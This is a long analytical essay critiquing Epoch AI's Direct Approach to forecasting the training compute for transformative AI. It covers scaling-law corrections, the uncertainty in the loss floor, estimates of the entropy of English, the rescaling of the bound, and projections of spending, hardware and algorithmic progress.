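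The correction also affects the slowdown factor, s. Estimates of s from chatbot experiments assumed that GPT-4 had a reducible loss of 0.14 nats. The corrected law gives 0.08, which lowers those estimates by about two fifths. Under the corrected law, lowering s by that much raises the compute requirement about 15-fold. So a forecaster who calibrates s on an existing model should use the same scaling law for the calibration and the forecast.

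Later work supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that reads data points directly from the drawing instructions in a PDF. The program recovered 115 of DeepMind's runs. Refitting the scaling law to these runs gave an interval about 0.045 wide for the exponent that DeepMind had reported to within 0.001. This rules out careless tracing of the chart as the cause of the discrepancy.

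*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tested several ways of fitting the reconstructed data by holding back a fifth of the runs. Kernel regression and a neural network both predicted the held-out runs better than the Chinchilla formula did, which is a good reason to prefer them within the range of the data. But they don't supply a floor, and the data do little to constrain a flexible curve far outside that range, where the Direct Approach needs a prediction. The study's exponents were also close to the corrected ones, including the 0.178 for compute.

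### Extrapolating over many orders of magnitude

The worked example extrapolates far beyond the DeepMind data. The largest run in one standard version of that data used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the example needs about eight orders of magnitude more compute with the corrected law, or about ten with the original.

Sempere was concerned about the number of free parameters in the law. Five constants aren't many for 240 training runs, but quite different sets of five can fit those runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four collections of training runs, including DeepMind's. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the collection, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most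 and least optimistic curves.

Some of that range arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, and a finer search usually narrows the range. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. And 300 times is only two and a half orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that both the constants and the form of the law are uncertain, but their calculation assumes both are correct.

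The choice of formula can matter even more than the choice of constants. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does, and added one exponent to allow for this:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

This k is unrelated to the horizon length. Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. A k of 0.31 best fit the team's own collection of 134 runs. In predictions for larger runs, at around 10^22 FLOP, the average error was 5.2% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.7% with the new one.

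The published constants let us repeat the worked example with both formulas. Reducing the reducible loss to 0.0167 nats takes about 5 × 10^30 FLOP under the Chinchilla formula and about 5 × 10^38 under the new formula, which was fitted to the same runs. At 10^21 FLOP, the two formulas predict total losses within 2% of each other.

On DeepMind's original measurements, Videau and colleagues found a k much closer to 1, and the extra exponent hardly improved the predictions, so the worked example isn't necessarily wrong by eight orders of magnitude. But a developer in 2026 doesn't train on DeepMind's 2022 dataset, and on newer data the better formula has the loss approaching its floor much more slowly. A forecaster should try both formulas before choosing a range.

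### How much depends on E

At the target, the reducible loss is only 1% of the total and the rest is E, which makes a scaling law awkward to use. The Direct Approach works almost entirely at budgets so large that E dominates the loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which examines another of DeepMind's fitting methods, excludes such budgets because extrapolation no longer helps to choose between training runs there.

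Experiments measure the total loss. Only the fitted formula divides it into a floor and a reducible part, and the data determine that division loosely. For a training run of 10^21 FLOP, well within the range of DeepMind's experiments, the unrounded original law predicts a loss of 2.30 and the corrected law 2.31. But the original has a floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of 0.60, while the corrected law has 1.82 and 0.49. Either law can be used to predict the next model's loss, but the Direct Approach uses only the reducible part, which differs by about a fifth between them.

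Suppose first that the fitted curve exactly predicts the losses models will reach, but its floor, E, isn't the true entropy of the text. If the entropy is 0.01 nats below E, a model with a reducible loss of 0.0167 diverges from human text by 0.0267. To meet the target divergence of 0.0167, its loss has to be within 0.0067 of E.

| True entropy compared with E | Distance from the floor that meets the target | Original law | Corrected law |
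|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats higher | 0.0267 | 1 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^28 |
| Equal | 0.0167 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 0.01 nats lower | 0.0067 | 8 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 0.02 nats lower | None | No amount suffices | No amount suffices |

An error of 0.01 nats is about 0.6% of E, and roughly the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read a loss from the colours of the chart. In the unfavourable direction, this error multiplies the compute by 390 under the original law and by 170 under the corrected one. It is over 30 times the ideal judge's target of 0.0003 nats.

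Statistical error in the fit matters less, because the other constants shift to compensate. If E is lower, the measured losses lie further above the floor, and the curve must fall more slowly to pass through them. One rough check holds the corrected law's predictions at 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP fixed, moves E by its standard error of 0.03, and recalculates the rest of the curve. The compute requirement then changes only about fourfold in either direction. A forecaster who wants to include the uncertainty in E should therefore refit all five constants together on resampled data. Drawing E alone from a range 0.03 wide would often make the target unreachable.

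A gap between the fitted E and the true entropy has no such compensation, so it matters a great deal whether the two are equal. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the irreducible term as the loss of the best possible predictor, which depends only on the text and the task, but the fitted E comes from one family of models.

Barnett accepted that a limited context could keep E above the true entropy, but still defended treating the two as the same. He argued that the entropy of a language is defined as the limit of better and better approximations, which is close to what the scaling law estimates. This is a good defence of the idea, but it doesn't help much with the numerical estimate, because the table above allows a gap of less than 0.0167 nats. If a judge can use a clue from the start of a long paper and models can't, the resulting loss has to fit within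 that gap, along with the effects of every other flaw.

A predictor's limited computing power can also leave a gap. Liu gives the example of a string of digits taken from far along in π, which looks completely random, with an entropy of ln 10 per digit, but actually has an entropy of zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the general point that what counts as random depends on how much computation the observer can do. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, but no practical program can distinguish its output from real randomness without the seed.

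On this view, E measures what language models of a certain kind can't predict, and an observer with unlimited computing power would be able to predict more. This is a serious problem for the ideal judge, but it matters less for a human judge, who can't recognise digits of π from far along the sequence either. A pattern that neither the models nor the judge can exploit shouldn't count against the model, so E may be a better floor for a human judge than the true entropy. The patterns that still matter are those that people notice and models miss, such as a contradiction between a paper's introduction and its conclusion.

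### Other estimates of the entropy of English

E can be checked against estimates that don't use a scaling law. Liu collected such estimates and converted them to bits per character, using an average of 4.5 characters per token. On that scale, the original E is 0.54 and the corrected E is 0.58.

Shannon's estimate came from a guessing game. A subject saw part of a text and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon derived upper and lower bounds on the entropy from the number of guesses. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character instead, and the growth of a player's bankroll gave an upper bound. Compression programs provide another upper bound, since no program can on average compress text below its entropy. The record in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, had reached a compression ratio of 8.88 by early 2024,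 and Liu extrapolates it to a limit of about 10.

Three newer papers add estimates. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a language model's average surprise at 2.56 nats per token, which it describes as consistent with about 1 bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counted which characters tend to follow which sequences, without using a language model, in long prose from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, after removing punctuation and digits. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334, for web text collected in August 2026, which 77 public models were unlikely to have seen in training. A byte of English is nearly always one character.

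| Estimate | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King's betting game | At most 1.3 |
| Hutter Prize record | At most 0.90 |
| Hutter Prize, extrapolated | About 0.80 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | About 1 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | 0.77 |
| Chinchilla law, corrected | 0.58 |
| Chinchilla law, original | 0.54 |
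| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

Most of the estimates that don't come from a scaling law are around 0.8 bits per character, so the Chinchilla figure is an outlier, as Liu notes. This doesn't show that E is too low, because DeepMind's larger models had already reached a loss below 2.5 nats per token, which is what 0.8 bits per character comes to at 4.5 characters per token. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, so either DeepMind's text is more predictable than the text in the other studies or the conversion is off. Liu converted with GPT-2's tokenizer on Wikipedia text, not with DeepMind's own tokenizer and data, and warns that the result depends heavily on how well the two match.

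Many of the figures are also only upper bounds on the entropy, which any predictor can provide. A lower bound requires showing that no better predictor exists, and Liu explains that in general no program can calculate such a bound. Shannon's lower bound holds only if the subject guesses optimally.

More importantly, none of these estimates is nearly precise enough. The target of 0.0167 nats per token corresponds to 0.005 bits per character. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a range about 20 times as wide, and they call the uncertainty in the floor their most important limitation. A forecaster can use the other estimates to catch a gross error in E, but not to check whether E is right to within 0.01 nats.

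### Web text, scientific text and how much text there is

DeepMind's scaling law describes loss on a broad collection of text, mostly from the internet, but the worked example applies it to a model that has to write scientific papers. Readers of Barnett's post questioned this more than once, because loss differs between kinds of text and scaling laws probably do too.

The fitted values vary with the training data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to models trained on different datasets. The loss floor, E, was 1.857 on Wikipedia and 1.367 on Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and articles. The method uses only the distance above the floor, so a different floor wouldn't matter by itself, as long as the forecaster measured it on the right text. But the exponents also change,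 and the compute requirement is very sensitive to them. The exponents vary by model family too. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested several public families on the same web text with the same assumed floor, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.19 to 0.31.

A model can also meet the target on average across the web while performing poorly on science. Suppose papers make up 2% of the text, and a model diverges from human writing by 0.050 nats per token on papers and 0.016 on everything else. Its average is 0.0167, which meets the target. But the median human judge would identify it after about 1,900 tokens of a paper, a third of the way through.

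According to one reader, developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get, so further data will mostly be about other things. The extra text could keep lowering the average loss without making the model any better at science. Another reader suggested that some of what looks irreducible in scientific text might be predictable to a system that could look at the world, for example by running the experiment itself.

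Barnett largely agreed with these criticisms. The method needed a scaling law for scientific text, but Barnett didn't have one and used the DeepMind results because they were the best data available on how language models scale. The forum post was meant to explain the method, and Barnett added the numerical forecast only after someone argued that it would make the post more interesting. This is a fair reply for a proposal, but anyone who uses the result as a forecast still has to justify substituting the DeepMind results or widen the range.

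The law also assumes that a developer can always get more text. Under the original law, the model in the worked example trains on 41 quadrillion tokens, or about five million for every person alive. The corrected law needs 610 trillion, or about 75,000 per person, the length of a short novel. A developer could use less text by training a larger model, but the data term alone must not exceed 0.0167 nats, so even an infinitely large model would need about 5 quadrillion tokens under the original law and 86 trillion under the corrected one. The correction matters even more for data than for compute, because it reduces the text needed from an impossible amount to one that is very hard to find.

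Developers can also train on the same text several times. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repetition raised the loss of small models by 2% to 4%, which is equivalent to losing a fifth to a third of the training compute. Those models were about 0.65 nats above their floor. The same percentage would matter far more close to the floor, where a 2% increase is 0.034 nats, twice the allowance in the worked example. Nobody has trained a model close enough to the floor to find out whether the penalty stays that large.

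Machine-written text is another possible source of training data. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create structure for a model to learn from, and point to AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from only the rules and games against itself. Such text might well improve a model's reasoning. But the Chinchilla law does not predict how quickly training on it would bring a model's writing closer to that of human scientists, so a developer who relied on machine-written text would need a new scaling law to calculate the training compute.

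## Deciding what the compute figure bounds

Under the corrected scaling law, the compute requirement for a single paper and the median human judge is 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is a soft upper bound only if a model needs a scientist's skill to pass for a scientist over the length of a paper, which is doubtful when the judge overlooks most of the evidence. Epoch later converted the bound into an estimate by rescaling it, which lowers 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32, but the argument for that particular adjustment is weak.

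### From indistinguishable to competent

The argument has five steps.

1. If a model is less skilled than human experts, the difference shows somewhere in what it writes.
2. A judge can use any difference that shows to tell the model from the experts.
3. The judge can't tell them apart over k tokens.
4. Therefore, over k tokens, the model is at least as skilled as the experts.
5. The scaling law gives the compute at which step 3 becomes true, so that much compute is enough.

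Steps 1 and 2 spell out Barnett's point in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that a judge could exploit any defect in competence. Barnett and Besiroglu trace the idea to Turing's imitation game. A post on the Poggio Lab blog argues for an extreme version, in which two situations are the same if we can't tell them apart "by any means whatsoever".

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model can be easy to tell from a human and still perform well. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model that is very good at Go but plays so unlike a human that a judge would identify it easily. A perfect imitation of a Go professional would have to reproduce the professional's mistakes at the same rate. Similarly, some of the compute in the estimate goes to copying scientists' habits of style, which a developer who only wanted good research wouldn't need.

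Imitating people may also take more compute than other ways of building a competent system. Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform society without automating science, in which case the compute needed to build a machine scientist would not matter. Epoch AI nonetheless thinks the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, provided that deep learning models trained to predict sequences remain the dominant approach. Barnett was less sure in the forum post, and warned that the bound could be far enough above the true requirement to make the method "fairly useless".

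Epoch is confident in the bound only "for a given set of parameter values". Sempere calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thinks the report should have said so more prominently. If k or the slowdown factor or the scaling law is wrong, the true compute requirement can be higher than the figure.

### When a few tokens decide the outcome

The training loss is an average over all tokens, but the quality of a paper may depend on a few of them. Suppose a paper requires ten decisive choices, such as which control to run or which explanation to rule out. Suppose also that experts always choose correctly and the model does so half the time. Each choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the model's divergence from human text, for a total of 6.9 nats.

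The median human judge allows a total of 93 nats over a paper (0.0167 nats for each of 5,600 tokens). If the model made all ten choices by tossing a coin, it would use only 7% of that total, but it would get all ten right in only about one paper in a thousand.

The ideal judge is much stricter and allows only 1.76 nats over the whole paper. If the entire allowance falls on decisive choices, the model still has only a 17% chance, e^(−1.76), of getting them all right.

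The model would do much better if its errors were spread evenly over the text. Even with the human judge's allowance, the ten choices would together add only 0.17 nats, and the model would get all ten right about 85% of the time. But an even spread seems unlikely. Branwen argued that models learn spelling and grammar early and reasoning last, so the loss that remains near the floor should be concentrated where the reasoning is hardest.

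Barnett conceded that the method uses "a somewhat dubious interpretation" of the loss, and that forecasters might need benchmark results instead. But some evidence supports the method. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Epoch AI cites David Owen's finding that predicted loss accounts adequately for performance on most of the tasks examined. Epoch AI also argues that economic value usually comes from doing many complementary things well, which makes an average a reasonable measure. This argument is more convincing for an office job than for a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

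### New discoveries

A reader of Barnett's post objected that significant papers go beyond anything in the training data. If so, the formula might measure only how coherently a model can rehash what people already know. Another reader wanted to test instead whether a model given only the information Newton had before he formulated the laws of motion would find equivalent laws.

Barnett answered that GPT-3.5 could already write novel poetry, even though one might expect a model to stay within its training distribution. On this view, language models learn to do what writers do and don't just copy what they have written. The reply is reasonable, and later models have given it more support. But it rests on observing models and not on the mathematics of the method, and the KL divergence gives very little information about rare ideas.

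Suppose a model's papers match an expert's except that one expert paper in a thousand contains an idea of a certain quality, compared with one in a million of the model's. This difference adds about 0.006 nats per paper to the divergence, so even the ideal judge would have to read around 300 papers to reach 90% confidence. The model is indistinguishable from a scientist over any one paper, but it produces such ideas a thousandth as often. If scientific progress depends mostly on a few exceptional papers, a model could pass the test without changing science much.

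The loss also mixes discovery with recall. Once someone makes a discovery, thousands of later papers may repeat it, and a model can predict those papers well by remembering the result. The Chinchilla law doesn't separate the two, but a forecaster could partly do so by measuring loss only on passages that introduce something new in papers written after the model's training data ends.

### Judges who can be fooled

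If the judge is human, the conclusion in step 4 should be the weaker claim that the judge would not notice any lack of skill in the model within k tokens.

Convergence Analysis defends using a human judge by arguing that AI is transformative when its output is good enough for people, even if an ideal Bayesian could still tell it from human work. This is clearly right for some work. If a client can't tell a model's advertising slogan from a professional's, the client loses nothing by using the model's.

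Cryptographers rely on a similar principle when they replace random numbers with pseudorandom ones, which is safe because attackers also have limited computing power. More generally, if a model fools a judge, it is good enough for uses no more demanding than the judge.

A paper can convince expert referees even if the drug it describes doesn't work. A human judge's slowdown factor is therefore easiest to defend for tasks where the goal is human approval, and hardest to defend for scientific research, the task Epoch chose. A judge who could rerun the experiments would avoid much of this problem, but wouldn't have a slowdown factor of 53.

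### Writing up an experiment that nobody ran

When a scientist writes "the sample melted at 84 degrees", the number comes from the sample. A language model that writes the same sentence without running the experiment has to guess the number and then continue as if it had been measured. One reader thought the method's statistical assumptions hide this difficulty because they leave out the events that come before a text. The reader expected this omission to bias the forecasts towards earlier dates, and expected faster progress in fields such as code and mathematics, where a model can easily act and see the result.

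The size of the penalty for guessing depends on what counts as the human distribution. If ten laboratories ran the experiment, they would all report about 84 degrees, so a judge who knew what human experts would write would know the temperature. A model choosing among ten equally plausible temperatures would add 2.3 nats at that point, more than the ideal judge allows for the entire paper. But the scaling law comes from models that couldn't run experiments either. If none of them could have known the temperature, the fitted floor includes their uncertainty as part of the entropy of text, and there is no penalty for guessing.

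Barnett's narrower claim is about reliable reasoning over long sequences and leaves aside the problem of models that make things up. Under it, the compute figure can still be an upper bound on the compute needed for a machine that thinks like a scientist.

### When the figure is too low

The true cost of imitating a scientist is higher than the calculated figure under any of these conditions:

- The judge overlooks errors that matter. With the ideal judge instead of the median human one, the corrected law's figure rises from 2 × 10^29 to 8 × 10^38 FLOP.
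- The reasoning is longer than the text. If k has to cover the 83,000 tokens of notes behind the paper in the earlier example, the figure rises to about 6 × 10^35.
- The fitted floor is above the entropy of expert text by more than the permitted divergence, so that no amount of compute is enough.
- Scientific text is harder to learn than web text. Barnett suggested correcting for this by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude.
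- The developer can't find enough text, in which case compute alone doesn't produce the model.

Even then, TAI might take less compute than the figure, because a more efficient route could more than make up for the error. But a number that is too low for one reason and too high for another is only an estimate. To use it as a bound, a forecaster needs to choose cautious values for every input, starting with a slowdown factor near 1.

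### The distribution over compute

Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a range of lengths and judges by drawing k and s from lognormal distributions that they got from Epoch's staff. They calculate the compute for each pair. Holding the original scaling law fixed, they get a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10^35 FLOP and a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Four fifths of the probability lies between 10^26 and 10^44 FLOP.

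The interactive model widens the range further by drawing the constants of the scaling law at random. It gives A and B standard deviations of 25, and the exponents α and β standard deviations of 0.05. Lowering both exponents by one standard deviation raises the median requirement from 10^35 to nearly 10^42, while raising both by the same amount reduces it to about 10^30.

Many of these combinations conflict with DeepMind's measurements. With both exponents low and the other constants unchanged, the formula predicts a loss of about 3.8 nats for a training run of 10^21 FLOP, compared with 2.3 from the fitted law. Drawing the constants separately therefore exaggerates this source of uncertainty, although the model leaves out the uncertainty in the choice of formula.

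### Accounting for the fact that TAI hasn't arrived

About 7% of the bell curve lies below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run in early 2023. A reader noticed that Barnett's notebook gave a 12% chance that TAI already existed, but only an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett didn't think 12% was too bad for a model whose inputs didn't include whether TAI had arrived, but had not yet worked out how best to correct it.

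The simplest correction is to delete all probability below 10^25 FLOP and scale up the rest, much as Cotra's biological anchors model does. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected this because it makes the probability jump from zero to a substantial value at 10^25. Most people who saw that 10^25 FLOP produced nothing close to TAI would also become more doubtful that 2 × 10^25 would be enough.

They instead treat the arrival of TAI as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment at a certain average rate. Let T be the compute requirement and C the size of the largest training run so far. With the settings in the interactive model, the rate is (C/T)^0.3 arrivals per year, so a year at exactly the required compute produces TAI with probability 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The probability of seeing no TAI over several periods is

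P(no TAI | T) = exp(−Σ tᵢ(Cᵢ/T)^0.3),

where tᵢ is the number of years spent at compute Cᵢ. Epoch enters eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each T by the chance of having seen no TAI if that T were correct.

| Requirement T | Chance of no TAI so far |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 46% |
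| 10^27 FLOP | 68% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 95% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 99.8% |

The update reduces the probability that the requirement is below 10^25 from about 7% to 0.3%, but raises the median by only one order of magnitude, to 10^36. Barnett and Besiroglu then read off, for each level of compute, the chance that a year at that level would produce TAI. This brings the median back to about 10^35.

Epoch's statement that the exponent of 0.3 merely sets the smoothing is fair for the median, but the exponent matters for estimates of early arrival. With an exponent of 1, a requirement of 10^27 would keep 99% of its prior probability instead of 68%. An exponent of 0.3 also implies that a year at a thousandth of the required compute has a 12% chance of producing TAI, which is hard to reconcile with calling that compute "required".

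### Turning the bound into an estimate

Until July 2023, Epoch's interactive model treated the upper bound as if it were the requirement itself. A commenter on Barnett's later writing made this complaint and argued that training TAI mainly by imitation would be very inefficient. By then Epoch was close to changing the model. On 31 July it began to multiply each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7:

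log₁₀ C′ = 25 + (5/7)(log₁₀ C − 25).

A requirement of 10^35 is ten orders of magnitude above 10^25. Five sevenths of ten orders of magnitude is 7.14, so the new requirement is 10^32.14, or about 1.4 × 10^32.

| Case | Bound (FLOP) | After rescaling | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, median human judge, corrected law | 2 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^28 | 16 |
| One paper, median human judge, original law | 2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 64 |
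| Median of the original distribution | 10^35 | 1.4 × 10^32 | 720 |
| One paper, ideal judge, original law | 4 × 10^42 | 4 × 10^37 | 100,000 |

The form of the adjustment makes some sense. The rescaling keeps every requirement above 10^25, where it should be, whereas dividing them all by a thousand would push some back below that. It also reduces the requirements most where the imitation test is strictest, and a very strict test probably requires the most unnecessary precision.

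The number 5/7 is harder to justify. Epoch explains on the model's page that the rescaling should put more probability on lower values, but gives no calculation behind the fraction. The rescaling lowers the median by 2.9 orders of magnitude, which agrees with Epoch's view that the bound is at most "a few" too high. So 5/7 seems to be more a judgment about the median than a measurement. Measuring it would require tasks for which researchers know both how much compute it takes to imitate humans and how little a competent system can use. The comparisons that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for chess and Go would be a start.

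Rescaling by 5/7 also narrows the forecast's distribution by more than a quarter. The distribution should be wider instead, because nobody knows how far the bound exceeds the true requirement.

An alternative is to subtract an uncertain excess from the bound, for example three orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of two, which allows a 7% chance that the supposed bound is too low. The update for TAI not having arrived yet should come after the subtraction, because TAI's absence is evidence about the true requirement. If the bound is 10^27 and the excess is three orders of magnitude, the true requirement is 10^24, and the update should make that combination much less likely. Epoch applies the update to the bound, where it has much less effect.

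| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound before any update | 10^26 | 10^35 | 10^44 |
| Bound after the non-arrival update | 10^29 | 10^36 | 10^44 |
| The same, rescaled by 5/7 | 10^28 | 10^33 | 10^39 |
| Uncertain excess subtracted, then updated | 10^28 | 10^34 | 10^42 |

These figures keep the original scaling law fixed and leave out the final step of calculating yearly chances. The last two rows agree at the low end, so the choice between them hardly affects the chance of very early TAI. They differ by about three orders of magnitude at the high end, where Epoch's fraction removes most of the scenarios in which TAI requires enormous amounts of compute.

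A forecaster could also use the bound as it is. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's model but defends it as useful for setting bounds. The same defence works for the Direct Approach if its inputs are cautious enough to give a real bound, but Epoch's default values for k and s are not cautious enough.

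### Barnett's own estimates

Barnett's personal estimates were narrower than the model's. Alongside the central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, Barnett's February 2023 forum post gave 10^40 as a reasonable "hard upper bound" for training TAI. Barnett based both on an impression of how long the Chinchilla model could reason coherently. The report's distribution puts about a quarter of its probability above 10^40, so Barnett evidently didn't share all of the uncertainty in the staff poll.

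By May, in the article on the compute-based framework, Barnett's distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The change of base year explains very little of the reduction, since Barnett estimated that one FLOP with 2023 algorithms was worth about two with 2022 algorithms. Barnett repeated the estimate to the commenter who had objected to using an upper bound, explaining that it made sense after lowering the original distribution by a few orders of magnitude for that reason. Two months later, Epoch's rescaling lowered 10^35 to almost exactly the same figure, which suggests that the fraction may have formalised a view Barnett already held.

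The commenter thought that even 10^32 FLOP was too high. GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3, and the commenter thought two more jumps of that size, to 10^29, was a reasonable guess for TAI. Barnett replied that better algorithms made the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 closer to a thousandfold in effective compute, so 10^32 was only 2.3 such jumps beyond GPT-4. Barnett thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that 10^29 would be enough.

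For the worked example, the nominal bound to use is the corrected scaling law's 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch's rescaling turns into an estimate of 1 × 10^28 FLOP. Both are below the 10^32 FLOP at the centre of Barnett's distribution, mainly because the example uses a single paper as its horizon and a scaling law that Barnett didn't yet have.

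## Turning the compute estimate into a date

The interactive model places TAI in the first year a developer can afford the required compute. With middle values for its inputs, the compute available to the largest training run, including gains from better algorithms, grows about ninefold a year until spending approaches a ceiling around 2030. Under these assumptions, a developer reaches the worked example's 10^28 FLOP in 2026 and Epoch's rescaled median requirement of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP in 2031.

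### From dollars to effective compute

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

Spending and hardware price-performance determine physical compute, and adjusting for algorithmic progress gives effective compute. Epoch AI counts transformative AI (TAI) as achieved once effective compute exceeds the requirement. The model samples its inputs at random, projects them through the century and repeats this many times. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs that have met the requirement by then. The forecast doesn't include time for deploying the system or for the economy to respond.

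| Input | 80% range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2023 | Fixed | $61 million |
| Growth in that cost | 146% to 246% a year | 196% |
| Ceiling on the cost, as a share of world output | 0.0137% to 1.46% | 0.14% |
| Growth of world output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | 1.9% |
| FLOP per dollar in 2023 | Fixed | 4 × 10^17 |
| Extra hardware gains from specialisation | 0.04 to 0.25 OOM a year | 0.10 |
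| Algorithmic progress in computer vision | 0.244 to 0.775 OOM a year | 0.4 |
| Multiplier for applying that rate to TAI | 0.36 to 1.24 | 0.66 |
| Limit on total algorithmic gains | 2.2 to 12 OOM | 5.2 |

The starting cost is a tentative estimate for GPT-4, adjusted for a year's growth. Since spending grows much faster than the world economy, a plain extrapolation would soon have one training run costing more than everything the world produces. The model prevents this with a ceiling, l, and replaces the extrapolated spending, v, with

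l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

When v is far below the ceiling, this adjustment hardly changes it. When v equals the ceiling, developers spend 63% of the ceiling, and after that their spending can grow only about as fast as world output.

For hardware, Epoch starts from an existing projection of how fast top graphics processors (GPUs) will get and assumes that each costs $5,000. It then adds gains from specialising chips for AI, up to a total of 250-fold. The precedent is Google's first TPU, a chip designed for AI, which was 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of its time. The model also assumes that developers keep chips longer when progress slows. They replace a chip after three years if speeds rise 30% a year, but after twelve if progress stops, so each dollar buys more computation even though chips are no faster.

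A reader of Barnett's forum post thought its projections of hardware costs were optimistic. Memory density had nearly stopped improving, and manufacturers were struggling to make the smallest chips reliably, so the reader expected progress to slow towards the end of the decade. Another reader replied that smaller transistors aren't the only way to make computation cheaper. The specialisation input partly addresses this concern, though its values come from a poll of Epoch's staff.

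The estimate of algorithmic progress starts from the rate measured for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Epoch's staff guessed how much slower or faster progress towards TAI would be, and their middle guess lowers the rate to 0.27 OOM, or a factor of 1.8, a year. Total algorithmic progress is limited in the same way as spending, and the middle value of the limit allows algorithms to become about 160,000 times as efficient as in 2023.

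### One run, year by year

The run below uses the middle values and keeps the working life of a chip constant. Epoch's appendix doesn't give yearly figures for the GPU projection it refers to, so the run assumes that GPU performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023).

| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Physical compute | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute |
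|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $61 million | 4.0 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | $180 million | 6.6 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | $530 million | 1.1 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 3.4 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | $1.6 billion | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^27 | 6.3 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| 2027 | $4.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| 2028 | $13 billion | 5.1 × 10^18 | 6.8 × 10^28 | 21 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
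| 2029 | $37 billion | 8.4 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^29 | 39 | 1.2 × 10^31 |
| 2030 | $89 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 72 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2031 | $162 billion | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.8 × 10^30 | 133 | 5 × 10^32 |

The worked example's nominal bound of 2 × 10^29 FLOP corresponds to 2028, two years after the date for the rescaled estimate. The unscaled median of 10^35 FLOP corresponds to 2036.

Spending contributes nearly half of the growth up to 2031, measured in orders of magnitude, and very little after that. Later growth comes almost entirely from better hardware and algorithms, until those reach their limits too.

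| Period in this run | Growth in effective compute | Time for each factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2028 | About 9 times a year | 1 year |
| 2032 to about 2040 | About 3 times a year | 2 years |
| After 2047 | About 1.3 times a year | 8 years |

If GPUs also stopped improving, only growth in world output would still increase the compute available for training, and a tenfold increase would take more than a century. The same error in the compute requirement can therefore shift the date by a year or by decades, depending on how large the requirement is.

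### Two rates of spending growth on one page

The main text of Epoch's page gives spending growth of 146% to 246% a year. The appendix, which is supposed to reproduce the default settings, gives a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3%. These can't both be right, since spending would roughly triple each year at the main text's rates.

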